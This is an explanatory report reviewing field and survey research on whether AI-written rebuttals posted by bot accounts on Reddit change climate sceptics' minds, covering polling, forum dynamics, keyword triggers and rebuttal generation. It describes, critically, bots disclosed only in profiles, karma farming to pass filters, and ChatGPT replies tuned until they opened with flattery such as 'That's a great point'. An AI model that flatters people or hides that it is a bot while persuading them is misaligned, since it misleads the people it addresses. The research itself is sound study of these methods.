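# Can AI-written counterarguments change climate sceptics' minds in online forums? What the field experiments show

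## The question and what is needed to follow it

Climate sceptics doubt that the climate is warming, that humans cause the warming, or that it does serious harm. Many discuss these doubts in online forums. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent rebuttal to a forum post in seconds, and researchers have begun to test whether such rebuttals change minds. Most of the tests recruit volunteers and survey them. Only one published study appears to have posted AI-written replies to climate sceptics in their own forums and observed the results.

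For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), Zhong, Phadke and colleagues posted 62 replies on the discussion site Reddit in 2023, and 42 of them drew a response. The researchers concluded that the replies were "unable to change climate change deniers' opinions", based on their reading of what sceptics wrote back. They asked nobody about their beliefs before or after, and they describe no comparison group of sceptics who received no reply. AI-written counterarguments can get sceptics to respond, but this study, the only direct test, reported no changed minds and was far too small to settle whether a few had changed.

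### What sceptics doubt, and how many people share the doubt

A *sceptic* here is a person who holds any of the three doubts above; some papers use "denier" instead. A *supporter* is a person who accepts the scientific consensus on climate change. Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) describe a scheme by the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf that divides the doubts into trend scepticism (about warming), attribution scepticism (about human cause) and impact scepticism (about harm). Anyone who writes a rebuttal needs to know which doubt the reader holds, because a chart of rising temperatures does not address the doubt of someone who accepts the warming but attributes it to the sun.

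Flat denial of warming is the least common of the three. For *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 US adults in March 2026. Twelve per cent said there was no solid evidence of warming, 22% attributed it mostly to natural patterns and 17% were not sure. The largest group, 48%, said human activity was the main cause, a share that has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports from the same survey that roughly three-quarters of adults think climate change is doing at least some harm in the United States. The other quarter or so see little or no harm, or gave no answer.

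Among Americans, three-quarters of Democrats and people who lean Democratic say human activity is the cause of climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Education does not narrow the gap. Among Republicans, 48% of those with a postgraduate degree blame natural patterns, compared with 29% of those who went no further than high school. This correlation doesn't show how sceptics respond to a good argument, but it fits poorly with the idea that they simply lack information.

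Western Europeans are less sceptical about climate change. YouGov polled people in Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain before the UN climate summit of November 2025. In each country, between 1% and 5% said climate change was not happening, and between 14% and 22% said human activity was not the cause.

All these figures depend on the wording of the question. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found in April that 59% of Americans named humans as the main cause of warming, eleven points more than Pew had found a month earlier. Pew asks about the existence of warming and its cause in one question, which probably explains part of the difference. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 16% said warming was not happening and another 16% did not know. When interviewers pressed the undecided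 for a best guess, the share saying it was not happening rose to 22%.

Polls can also suggest a change of mind where there may have been none. The polling centre AP-NORC reported in *Most Americans have been affected by extreme heat this year* (2026) that 66% of US adults believed in July 2026 that climate change was happening, down from 73% in September 2025. The 73% came from a separate annual survey that AP-NORC runs with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. The 2026 edition of that survey put the figure at 74%, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population*. Much of the apparent fall may therefore come from differences between the two surveys. An experimenter who hopes to detect a shift of two or three points has to allow for noise of this size.

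National polls do not describe the people who post in a sceptic forum. In the Yale and George Mason survey, only one in ten Americans said they were "extremely" or "very" sure warming was not happening. Regular posters are presumably more like that tenth than like the people who told Pew they were not sure.

### How Reddit works

Reddit consists of thousands of separate forums called *subreddits*, each with its own subject, rules and habits. Their names start with "r/". A user starts a discussion with a *post*, which can be a link, a picture or text. Other users write *replies* to the post and to each other's replies. A *counterargument reply* is a public reply that disputes the claim in a post. In the experiments discussed here, a language model wrote all or part of each counterargument reply. Most subreddits are open to anyone, and many readers never post or reply.

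Users vote posts and replies up or down. The balance of votes, called the *score*, affects how prominently Reddit displays the text. Replies with high scores tend to appear near the top of a discussion, while those with low scores appear further down and may be collapsed. Votes on an account's posts and replies also feed into its *karma*, a public points total that roughly measures its standing. Many subreddits turn away accounts that are very new or have little karma, which makes it harder for researchers to use newly created accounts.

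Volunteer *moderators* run each subreddit. They write its rules, remove posts and *ban* accounts (bar them from posting there), and they need not explain why. Subreddits on the same topic can therefore have opposite rules. *How Climate Disinformation Spreads*, from the Boston University Climate Disinformation Initiative, notes that r/climate and r/climatechange prohibit climate scepticism, while r/climateskeptics exists for it. That subreddit dates from 2008 and had about 43,000 subscribers when Zhong and colleagues studied it. A researcher who wants to argue with sceptics on Reddit mostly has to do so in forums where sceptics set the rules.

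In r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment shifts a user's view, the user awards it a *delta*, a mark that everyone can see. Sceptic forums have no such custom, so when a sceptic's view shifts there without the sceptic saying so, there is no record of it.

A *bot account* is a Reddit account run by software. It typically scans a subreddit for chosen words and posts a reply when one appears. Some subreddits ban bots. An honest operator labels the account as a bot, though far fewer readers see a label in the account's profile than one in every reply.

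### How a language model writes a counterargument

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The instructions a researcher gives it are called the *prompt*. A prompt for a counterargument might include the sceptic's post, the claim to dispute (say, that today's warming is no faster than natural warming thousands of years ago) and limits on form, such as fewer than eighty words, a courteous tone, one link to a source and a question at the end. A few sample replies help to set the style, and Zhong and colleagues included some in their ChatGPT prompts. The model returns a draft within seconds and will usually word it differently on a second attempt. A person should then check the draft, because models make mistakes in a confident tone and sometimes cite studies that do not exist. Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress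 this risk in their review of the field, *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and add that experimental results depend on the prompt and the version of the model. A failure with the ChatGPT of 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### An answer, a civil answer, a changed belief, changed behaviour

In an invented example, a user of r/climateskeptics posts a photo of a ski resort deep in snow in late April and asks how anyone can still believe in global warming. A bot account compliments the picture and replies that the weather at one resort in one spring is weak evidence about the planet's average temperature, and that warmer air carries more moisture, which can mean heavier snow where it is still cold enough. It links to a global temperature record and asks what the user would expect to see if the world were warming. The user replies,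 "Fair question, and thanks for not calling me an idiot. I looked at your link. Half those weather stations are next to airports, so of course they read warm."

This reply did well by two measures, since the user answered it and his answer was friendly. He also opened the source, but he did so to find a flaw. If asked how sure he is, from 0 to 100, that the climate is warming, he would say 20, as he would have the day before.

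The first outcome, an answer, is the easiest to count. The *reply rate* is the share of posted counterarguments that drew at least one written answer. It measures attention, and an insulting or plainly wrong counterargument might well draw an answer more often than a good one. Attention also need not mean approval. Oswald and Bright (2021), in *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, found that posts contradicting the majority view in a sceptic subreddit got more comments but lower scores than posts that agreed with it.

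A *hostile reply* is one that contains insults, contempt or anger. Either human readers or a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, decides which replies qualify, and both make mistakes, for example with sarcasm. A calm tone may be worth having for its own sake because it keeps a conversation going, but it doesn't show that someone has changed their mind. A person can stay polite without being persuaded, or reply with abuse and privately concede the point a week later.

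*Belief change* is a measured shift in what a person thinks is true. To measure it, researchers have to ask people what they believe, ideally using the same question before and after they read the counterargument. Public posts are a poor substitute because people have reasons to hide a change of mind from a community they belong to. Posts also provide no evidence about silent readers, who may well outnumber the one person a reply addresses.

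Changed behaviour is a more distant outcome still. It could mean that a sceptic stops repeating a false claim, leaves the forum, votes differently or buys a different car. Schäfer and colleagues found that AI-written climate messages and conversations sometimes shift attitudes temporarily, but that evidence of lasting changes in behaviour is lacking.

### How an experiment isolates an effect

Suppose researchers reply to 500 sceptical posts, question the posters a month later and find them a little less sceptical than before. The replies may have caused the change, but a heatwave during that month could also have caused it, or the researchers may have happened to pick people who were already wavering.

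*Random assignment* deals with both problems. Something like a coin toss decides whether each poster gets a reply. Those who get none form the *control group*. In a survey experiment, the control group often reads or discusses something unrelated, so that both groups spend their time similarly. Because chance alone divided the people, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and the heatwave affects both. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the replies are the likely reason.

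Studies measure belief on different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the *standard deviation* (SD). It describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. The size of an effect is then

effect in SD = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ SD.

Suppose sceptics rate their belief in human-caused warming on a 100-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points. If the treated group averages 32.5 and the control group 30, the effect is 2.5 ÷ 25, or 0.1 SD. In persuasion research, an effect of 0.1 SD is small and one of 0.4 SD, or ten points on this scale, is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated sceptic scores higher than 54% of the control group when the effect is 0.1 SD, and higher than 66% when it is 0.4 SD. Even the larger effect would raise the average only from 30 to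 40, leaving most sceptics below the midpoint of the scale.

Where an experiment takes place matters as much as how it assigns people to groups. A *field experiment* is run where people already are, on users who did not come to take part in a study. A *survey experiment* recruits people, usually for pay, and asks them what they believe before and after a message or a conversation. This measures belief directly, but the participants have agreed to give their attention, know they are being studied, and have no audience of fellow sceptics. A field experiment keeps the audience and the distractions, but can usually measure only what people write in public.

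Many people in a field experiment never read the message, and researchers allow for this with the *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. If a reply shifts belief by 0.2 standard deviations in those who read it, but only half of those assigned to get one read it, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.1. The smaller figure is relevant to deciding whether to post such replies on a large scale, and the larger one to judging the argument itself. Schäfer and colleagues note that much of the evidence on AI and climate beliefs comes from controlled settings and short-term measures. That evidence mostly concerns sceptics who had agreed to read or talk, whereas people who get an unrequested reply from a stranger on Reddit have not.

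## Choosing a forum: how sceptics answer disagreement when no bot is involved

In r/climateskeptics, the main test site for Zhong and colleagues, roughly 71% of all posts get at least one comment. About two-thirds of the replies the researchers posted drew a response, but this high rate may have little to do with the quality of the counterarguments if people there answer most things, and answer opponents most of all.

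The 71% comes from Oswald and Bright's data and is only a rough benchmark. It counts comments on posts that open a discussion, whereas many of the bots' replies appeared under other people's comments. The ideal benchmark would be the share of human-written counterarguments in the same discussions that draw an answer, but nobody appears to have published that figure, and Oswald and Bright's study is the closest substitute.

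### What happens to an opposing post

The two researchers collected 50,502 posts from r/climateskeptics. By then, the forum had more than 350,000 comments from over 13,000 users. Its only explicit rule banned disparaging the subreddit as a whole, and users regularly criticised sceptics there.

One of the researchers read 3,000 randomly chosen posts and labelled each as sceptical or *opposing*. Opposing posts, which supported the scientific consensus or attacked sceptics, made up about 9% of the sample. By reading the posts, the researcher could catch sarcasm and links to climate activists posted only to mock them. The other researcher labelled 100 of the same posts, and the two agreed on 86% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate (0.62, where 1 is perfect).

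To label the remaining posts, they used the fact that 92% of all posts were simply links to other websites. Each website received a code:

code = opposing posts linking to the site ÷ all hand-labelled posts linking to the site.

The Daily Caller, a conservative American news site, was linked in 46 hand-labelled posts, two of them opposing, so every post linking to it got a code of 2 ÷ 46, or 0.04. The Guardian, a newspaper that treats climate change as a serious threat, got only 0.175, because most users who linked to it were making a sceptical point. Another 17% of posts had no link or linked to a site missing from the sample. The researchers gave these the average code of the user's other posts or, if there was none, the average across all users.

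They then compared opposing posts with sceptical ones, adjusting for the year, weekday and hour of posting, whether the post contained a link, and whether someone had since deleted it.

| Opposing posts compared with sceptical posts | Hand-labelled sample | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 68% lower | 71% lower |
| Number of comments | 100% higher | 77% higher |
| Sentiment of comments | no difference | no difference |
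| Commenters' past contributions to the forum | 38% higher | 43% higher |
| Commenters' likelihood of commenting again | not tested | 21% higher |

So if a sceptical post had a score of 10 and five comments, a similar opposing post would have a score of about 3 and nine or ten comments. This is unusual, because scores and comments normally rise together on Reddit. Part of the reason may be that members who agree with a post can just upvote it, while those who disagree have something to write.

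The hand-labelled figures deserve more trust, although they rest on only about 280 opposing posts. The figures for all posts reuse the same labels, so they are not an independent check, and they treat every Guardian link alike, whether the user admired the article or ridiculed it. Posts without a link also drew 80% to 88% more comments than posts with one, a difference about as large as the one for opposition. An experimenter who compared a bot's written arguments with the forum's usual bare links would therefore be mixing the effect of opposition with the effect of leaving out a link.

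The 21% in the last row means that, at any given moment, someone who had just commented on an opposing post was 21% more likely to comment again than someone who had just commented on a sceptical one. The difference was about 50% in the first minute and shrank over the next hour or so. Much of it could therefore come from people continuing the same argument, which would be a weaker effect than renewed attachment to the forum.

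In the published version, *How Do Climate Change Skeptics Engage with Opposing Views Online?* (2022), Oswald and Bright conclude that light opposition "reinforced the community", and they favour preventive policies over active rebuttal. That goes further than their data, because they measured activity, and a forum can become busier without its members becoming more sceptical. A reader who quietly changed his mind and stopped posting would be hard to tell from one who got bored. They also did not record which side the commenters were on, so some of the extra comments presumably came from supporters backing up the post.

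The study was also observational. Users decided what to post and moderators decided what to remove. Opposing posts may have been blunter than sceptical ones, or about livelier topics, and adjusting for the time of posting does not control for either difference.

### Defending the group or enjoying the argument

Oswald and Bright explain the pattern with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. An attack on the group then feels like an attack on oneself, and the most committed members push back hardest. The greater experience of those who commented on opposing posts fits this account, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that some people like to argue. Such people would have written more in the past, would comment wherever they found an opponent, and would return within minutes because the opponent had replied.

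The researchers expected a threat to the group to provoke more negative comments, but found no sign of this. They also expected users who engaged with opposing views to drift away. When those users returned instead, the researchers interpreted that as identity defence too. Because identity defence could explain either outcome, neither would give it much support.

*Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)* (Bright, Marchal and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence from a much more extreme forum, the white nationalist site Stormfront, which has a special section for debate with opponents. Within that section, opposing posts drew more than twice as many responses as agreeing ones. But the people who responded there had, on average, over three times as many past contributions as those who responded elsewhere on the site, whichever side the opening post took. Commenting on an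 agreeing post in the debate section raised the likelihood of posting again by 20%, and commenting on an opposing one raised it by 14%. If a threat to the group brought people back, the increase should be larger for opposing posts. The section seems to have attracted long-time contributors who already wanted to debate.

Some evidence points the other way. After engaging with an opposing post, 23% of members went next to a section that allowed no dissent, compared with 20% after an agreeing post. We would expect this if members were seeking reassurance, though the difference is small. Moderators also sometimes said openly that they allowed opposing views so that members could practise the standard rebuttals, which looks a lot like organised defence of the group.

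People reply to disagreement even when they have no forum to defend. *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias* describes three experiments with 320 German students, in which participants who could reply to comments tended to choose ones they disagreed with. On Reddit, supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump interacted with each other more often than expected around the 2016 election, according to *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (2021). People may only want to correct what they think is wrong, so neither result shows that they enjoy arguing. But both suggest that sceptics' readiness to engage opponents on their forums is fairly ordinary.

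Identity defence is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it. Researchers could check by following the same accounts into subreddits unrelated to climate. People who argue just as readily about films or tax policy are probably not defending climate scepticism in particular. The answer matters to anyone planning to post counterarguments, because people who feel their group is threatened might become more entrenched, while those who argue for fun may just enjoy the exchange.

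### How much hostility is normal

The finding on sentiment is easy to over-read. Oswald and Bright scored each comment by counting its positive words and subtracting its negative ones, using a dictionary that labels individual words. "Wonderful, another honest expert" would probably score as positive, and a calm exchange about floods and disasters could score as negative. The researchers acknowledge that sarcasm and negation cause errors. Sceptics may have been as civil to opponents as to each other, or the dictionary may have missed a good deal of contempt.

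Studies of other forums and platforms find more hostility. In *From hashtags to hostility*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and colleagues (2025) applied a classifier trained to detect insults, threats and obscenity to a random sample of tweets about climate change. Sceptic communities on Twitter produced 2.75 times as many toxic tweets as communities that accept the science. When the researchers published a preliminary report on climate denialism, the reactions from sceptics were nearly five times as toxic as those from the other side. A public report about denialists provokes people more than a polite reply to one post does, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to Reddit.

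But uncivil debate was the most common topic in the Reddit climate discussions behind the University of Exeter's *No "echo chambers" in Reddit climate debate*, which covered nearly 94,000 users. Research by Nahema Marchal, described in the review *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), found that exchanges between liberals and conservatives on r/politics tend to be more hostile than others, and that the hostile ones are more likely to end early. The number of hostile replies to a bot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many a human opponent would have got in the same forum.

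### Three kinds of forum

A forum *for sceptics*, such as r/climateskeptics, reaches the people this report is about, and nearly every discussion concerns climate, so suitable posts are easy to find. But the active population is small. Some 13,000 commenters averaged about 27 comments each, and in forums like this a minority usually writes most of the comments. Metcalfe (2020) found that a few commenters dominated both a sceptic blog and a pro-science one, mostly addressing people who already agreed with them. A bot is therefore likely to reply to the same regulars repeatedly.

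Those regulars are used to scientific sources. Newer research on sceptic forums has looked more at what people post than at how they treat opponents. *The role of science in the climate change discussions on Reddit* (Cornale, Tizzani and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 years of posts and comments across the site. Scientific sites accounted for 8.0% of the links in r/climateskeptics and 7.2% in r/worldnews, a large general news forum. The count doesn't show whether users cited a paper fairly or picked one graph out of it. Still, a link to a journal won't be new to regulars in r/climateskeptics, and they may have a response ready. Across Reddit, only 5% of the links in replies to posts citing unreliable sites went to scientific sites, compared with 26% in replies to posts citing science.

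The main drawback of a sceptic forum is the pressure to hide a change of mind. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of gun debates with twenty Reddit users, found that fear of downvotes made them hesitate to contradict a group. The 70% lower scores in r/climateskeptics suggest that a sceptic who conceded a point in public could expect a lower score too.

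A *general conspiracy forum* offers a far larger audience. Zhong and colleagues also posted in r/conspiracy, which had about 2 million subscribers, and chose both subreddits partly because their rules explicitly allow bots. Climate is only one of many subjects there, and users who doubt climate change often distrust governments too. One user claimed that governments were rebranding ordinary wildfires as proof of climate change. A better explanation of fire statistics won't do much to persuade someone who thinks the statistics are part of the deception. Many readers will also have no firm view on climate, so the average effect across the forum would be a poor measure of the effect on sceptics.

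No study like Oswald and Bright's seems to exist for r/conspiracy. The nearest evidence is from Facebook, where *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017) found that of 9.8 million users who favoured conspiracy content, only 117,736, or 1.2%, had ever commented on a debunking post. Those who did later became more active on conspiracy posts, which the researchers called a backfire effect. But users willing to argue with debunkers may already have been more active. The 1.2% figure probably understates the share of users who would respond to a bot on Reddit, where a reply notifies them directly instead of appearing on a page they never visit.

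It is easier to start a discussion in a forum whose users ask to be challenged. One such forum, r/ChangeMyView, had over 3 million users in March 2023, and its topics include climate change. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), anyone who posts a view there must really hold it, explain it in at least 500 characters, be open to changing it and be ready to talk within three hours. Challengers must dispute some part of the view and may not be rude. Because posters are required to answer, the reply rate is nearly meaningless, but users record changes of mind with deltas.

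The drawback of r/ChangeMyView is who takes part. *Change My View?* (2026) notes that users select themselves for good-faith debate and that polarising political topics are under-represented. A sceptic who posts there has already accepted that he might be wrong, which few regulars of r/climateskeptics have done. Changing minds there would be encouraging evidence about open-minded doubters but weak evidence about other sceptics.

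A sceptic forum is the right place to test whether counterarguments can move committed sceptics, provided the experiment includes its own baseline. A researcher could randomly assign sceptical posts to receive an AI-written counterargument, a human-written one, or a friendly comment that disputes nothing, all from the same labelled account. If the friendly comments drew as many replies as the counterarguments, the reply rate would not be evidence that the arguments had engaged anyone.

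## How the AI-written replies were made and posted on Reddit

Zhong and colleagues worded their replies with great care but took much less care in choosing which posts to answer. Of the 62 replies they posted, 20 were in discussions about other topics. Moderators of r/climateskeptics also banned several of the accounts, which kept the experiment small.

### Finding the forum's vocabulary

The researchers wanted each reply to include a term that sceptics use among themselves, hoping that familiar vocabulary would make sceptics less likely to feel that their group was under attack. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers could not test it because they posted no plainly worded replies for comparison.

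To find the terms they used SAGE, a statistical method that Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing introduced in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text* (2011). SAGE compares how often a word occurs in one body of text with how often it occurs in a background text. It works with the natural logarithm of the ratio:

deviation = ln(frequency in the forum ÷ frequency in the background).

A word that is equally common in the forum and the background has a deviation of zero, and a word that is 15 times as common in the forum has a deviation of ln 15, or 2.71. This formula alone favours very rare words, because three uses of a word that hardly anyone writes elsewhere produce a very large ratio. SAGE therefore penalises every deviation from zero. The simplest penalty roughly amounts to subtracting a fixed number from an over-used word's count before taking the ratio. If what remains is no more than the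 background predicts, the deviation is zero.

The table shows invented figures for a million words of forum text, with a penalty of 5.

| Word | Count in the forum | Count the background predicts | Deviation without penalty | Deviation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| temperature | 900 | 300 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| albedo | 300 | 20 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| thermohaline | 3 | 0.1 | 3.40 | 0 |

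With the penalty, "albedo" (the share of sunlight that a surface reflects) tops the list. The penalty barely changes its deviation because 300 uses are solid evidence. Otherwise, "thermohaline" would come first based on three uses, possibly all by the same person.

Zhong and colleagues compared the words used in r/climateskeptics with those used in r/conspiracy and r/conservative. They dropped words that were generic, had other common meanings or had not come up often in the previous three months, then read how the forum used the rest. Some of the remaining terms are insider language. "Gas bad" mocks what sceptics take to be the activists' whole argument, and "freeze ray" belongs to a theory that greenhouse gases can cool things down. But the list also includes "aerosols", "albedo" and "greenhouse effect", which are standard terms in climate science.

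The choice of comparison forums probably explains this. Neither is about climate, so the method picked up words common to climate discussion in general as well as words typical of sceptics. A comparison with r/climate or r/climatechange would have filtered out much of the general climate vocabulary. SAGE can also estimate the effects of topic and viewpoint separately and add them together, which Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate with a blog post about climate change written from a right-wing perspective. The distinction mattered because 12 of the 42 on-topic replies went to people who already accepted the science.

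### Drafting, editing and screening

The researchers next came up with an objection to the way sceptics used each term and wrote a set of messages. Six researchers revised these in group sessions to make them more polite and respectful. The team then gave sample messages to ChatGPT and asked for more in the same style, partly to test whether a language model could write replies in bulk. People checked everything ChatGPT produced.

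One published example answers the argument that the climate also changed in the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. ChatGPT's draft began, "There is a basic difference between mid-Holocene trends and current global trends." It described the earlier changes as much more gradual, followed by the claim that "this has been proven by researchers as well", a link to a Rutgers University news page, and a question about whether the faster rate today was a concern. The edited reply began, "Thanks for sharing. You might consider whether there is a difference". The edit also replaced the claim of proof with "There is some research on this you can check", but kept the sentence about the rate of change as it was.

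The edit added courtesies, but it also turned an assertion into a suggestion and a proof into some research. These changes may well keep a sceptic reading, but they also make the case sound weaker than it is.

Finally, the researchers checked the messages with EmoRoBERTa, a classifier that assigns an emotion such as curiosity or anger to a text, and adjusted them until positive emotions outweighed negative ones. A side effect is flattery, since the easiest way to make a message positive is to praise the person it addresses. One published reply opens with "That's a great point" before disputing the point. Another includes a remark that it is "fascinating to explore the scientific evidence" on greenhouse gases and a question about the reader's view, but no argument.

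*Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Every statement in a rebuttal must be verifiable against a given piece of evidence, and the rebuttal must refute every false statement in the original claim. The edited mid-Holocene reply nearly meets this standard, provided the linked page supports it. The "fascinating" reply contains no false statements but doesn't refute any. Counting both as counterarguments makes it less clear what the experiment tested.

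### Five accounts and three phases

The team created five Reddit accounts and identified them as research bots in their profiles, but not in the replies. The researchers then spent a few weeks commenting in video game subreddits, such as r/HadesTheGame, until each account had about 100 karma points. Reddit users call this *karma farming*. It gets an account past automatic filters, but a moderator who checks an unfamiliar climate bot's history and finds gaming tips may still distrust it.

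A program then watched for the chosen terms. When one appeared in a post or comment, a bot replied with a message written for that term. Deployment had three phases:

1. In a three-day pilot, the program sent the researchers an email whenever it found a term. They read the post and tailored a reply to it.
2. Two bots then selected and posted messages automatically, taking turns at 30-minute intervals so that neither account posted too often.
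3. The researchers tried to scale this up in r/climateskeptics. They became "too visible" there, in their own words, and moved to r/conspiracy, where they finished on 6 October 2023.

In the pilot, a person read each post and adapted the reply to it, which is the hardest part of the job. The automated bots in the later phases skipped this step. Zhong and colleagues pool all 62 replies and do not report how many came from each phase, so readers can't tell whether the tailored ones did better.

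### Bans and a blackout

The moderators of r/climateskeptics banned several accounts without explanation and did not answer the researchers' appeals. The researchers had checked beforehand that other bots were active in both forums. With fewer accounts, they could not post enough replies to compare different kinds of message statistically.

They suspect that the bans reflect a community rejecting outside attempts to discuss climate science, which may be right. But Oswald and Bright found that users regularly criticise sceptics in that forum, so disagreement alone doesn't usually seem to get people banned. Moderators had other reasons to be annoyed, since the replies were unrequested, resembled one another, and were off topic about one time in five. A pro-science forum might well have banned the same accounts. A bot that posted equally often without disputing anything would have helped to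 separate the two explanations.

The experiment also overlapped with a protest on Reddit. In April 2023 the company announced changes to its API, the interface through which outside programs read and post, and these threatened tools that many moderators relied on. Almost 7,000 subreddits went private in protest on 12 June, and blackouts continued on and off for the rest of the month. r/climateskeptics stayed open, but its traffic may still have changed, since users locked out of their usual forums could have moved there or left Reddit altogether. The researchers carried on because they did not know when the protest would end. They had no comparison group, so they could not measure any disruption the protest caused.

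### Why a keyword trigger misfires

Ten of the 46 replies in r/climateskeptics were off topic, as were 10 of the 16 in r/conspiracy. In one r/conspiracy discussion that had nothing to do with climate, a user mentioned "chaos theory" and the bot replied with a message about climate.

Much of the difference between the forums comes from how much of their discussion concerns climate. Suppose that "chaos theory" appears in one of every 100 climate posts and one of every 1,000 other posts. In a forum where 9,500 of 10,000 posts concern climate, the trigger fires on 95 climate posts and perhaps one other. In a forum where only 200 of 10,000 posts do, it fires on two climate posts and about ten others, so most of the alarms are false even though the term is just as characteristic of climate posts. SAGE measures how typical a word is of a forum, but choosing a trigger requires estimating how likely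 someone who uses the word is to be making a particular claim, which depends on what else people in the forum talk about.

In r/climateskeptics, where nearly everything is about climate, the misfires instead happened because a term can come up in passing while the discussion is about something else. A keyword also doesn't show the writer's stance. It matches comments by a sceptic who says the greenhouse effect is a myth, a supporter who explains the effect, and someone quoting a sceptic to make fun of him. It misses a sceptic's comment that the beach looks the same as it did in his childhood, which is a clear claim about sea level.

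A current language model can read the opening post and the whole chain of replies before the program posts a reply. It could decide whether the discussion is about climate, whether the user is asserting a claim or quoting one, exactly what the claim is, and whether somebody has already answered it. If any of this is unclear, the program should post nothing. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) includes a prompt for part of this task, in which a model assigns a comment to one of eight categories. These include denying that warming is happening, denying that humans cause it, attacking people who call for action, and "not relevant", an option the Reddit bots lacked.

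Such a filter would make mistakes too. Erik Nisbet, a communications researcher at Northwestern University, and colleagues tested models on CARDS, a collection of about 28,900 paragraphs from 53 sceptic websites and blogs. General-purpose models did worse than ones trained on climate claims, according to the 2025 Science News report *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models*. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. An experimenter should still check a sample of the filter's decisions by hand in the forum where the bot will run, because a prompt could fail in a new forum, as a word list did.

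### Generating better rebuttals

Since 2023, researchers have worked more on what a climate rebuttal should contain. John Cook, who founded the debunking website Skeptical Science, co-wrote *Generative Debunking of Climate Misinformation* (Zanartu, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024). Its models had to write a "truth sandwich", which states a fact, mentions the myth once, explains its fallacy, and ends with a fact again. For the myth that carbon dioxide is simply plant food, the rebuttal acknowledges that plants need the gas, then explains that the argument oversimplifies by leaving out heat stress, drought and extreme weather.

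The team tried three systems. GPT-4 worked from one general prompt. Google's PaLM 2 also received a prediction of the fallacy and an example answer to a similar myth. Mixtral, an open-weights model, worked through four separate prompts, searched the web for its opening fact and used a database of refuted claims for its closing one. Three non-experts and one expert in climate misinformation, who all co-wrote the study, rated rebuttals of 20 myths from 1 (major flaws) to 3 (excellent). They did not know which system had written each rebuttal.

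The non-experts rated Mixtral's facts highest, with an average of 2.41, but the expert rated them lowest, at 1.75, and preferred GPT-4's, at 2.13. Mixtral's facts tended to be specific, which made them sound convincing. One myth was that climate depends on innumerable variables, of which carbon dioxide is just one. Mixtral's rebuttal was that carbon dioxide traps heat, with a citation to NASA. The non-experts gave this true fact full marks, but the expert gave it the lowest score because the myth was about whether anyone can model such a complex system. Only the expert noticed an error in another rebuttal, which said there were no legitimate predictions of an ice age in the 1970s when there were a few.

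The study was small, with one expert and 20 myths, and because each model had its own prompts, it can't show whether the model or the prompts made the difference. Zanartu and colleagues called their system "not currently fit for broader deployment". That verdict applies to models that are now more than two years old, but the finding about the raters will probably hold for longer because it concerns people. Zhong and colleagues had humans check every message for quality and relevance, but they don't mention a climate scientist among the checkers. Regular users of r/climateskeptics would have immediately spotted an error like the one about the ice age.

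Expert editing seems worth the effort. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026), 23 experts revised model-written replies to posts that combined hatred with false claims. Only 40% of the replies were adequate before editing, and the revisions made the replies substantially more natural and complete. Judging by their published example, the Reddit researchers edited mainly for politeness.

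A reply also has to fit the particular worry in the post. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini wrote sound but generic rebuttals when it received only the tweet. When the prompt also named the tweet's concerns, such as rushed testing or hidden motives, the rebuttals addressed them. For climate, writers can now start from a table, described on Skeptical Science, in which Flack and colleagues (2026) break common myths into their stated and unstated premises and name the fallacy in each.

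Other systems look up evidence before writing a rebuttal or checking a claim. In *Using Large Language Models to Detect and Debunk Climate Change Misinformation* (2026), GPT-4 searched about 38,000 passages from scientific sources, and experts rated its rebuttals 4.9 out of 5 for scientific grounding. The paper is inconsistent about whether these rebuttals beat human fact-checks or only came close, so the score deserves some caution. *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (2025), by Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, presents Climinator, a fact-checking system in which models generate arguments from different scientific viewpoints and another model mediates between them. Such a system could check a draft reply before a bot posts it.

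Looking up evidence works best for claims about the physical world. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a competition in matching climate claims to scientific abstracts, found that claims of harmless impacts were the easiest to refute, while attacks on climate solutions, or on the science and the movement, were the hardest. Yet Skeptical Science reports that when Cook's team ran a classifier over five million tweets about climate, more than half of the misinformation consisted of personal attacks or conspiracy theories.

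All of these studies assessed the quality of rebuttals, but none posted them to sceptics in a forum. A higher expert score is therefore at most a reason to expect a better result on Reddit.

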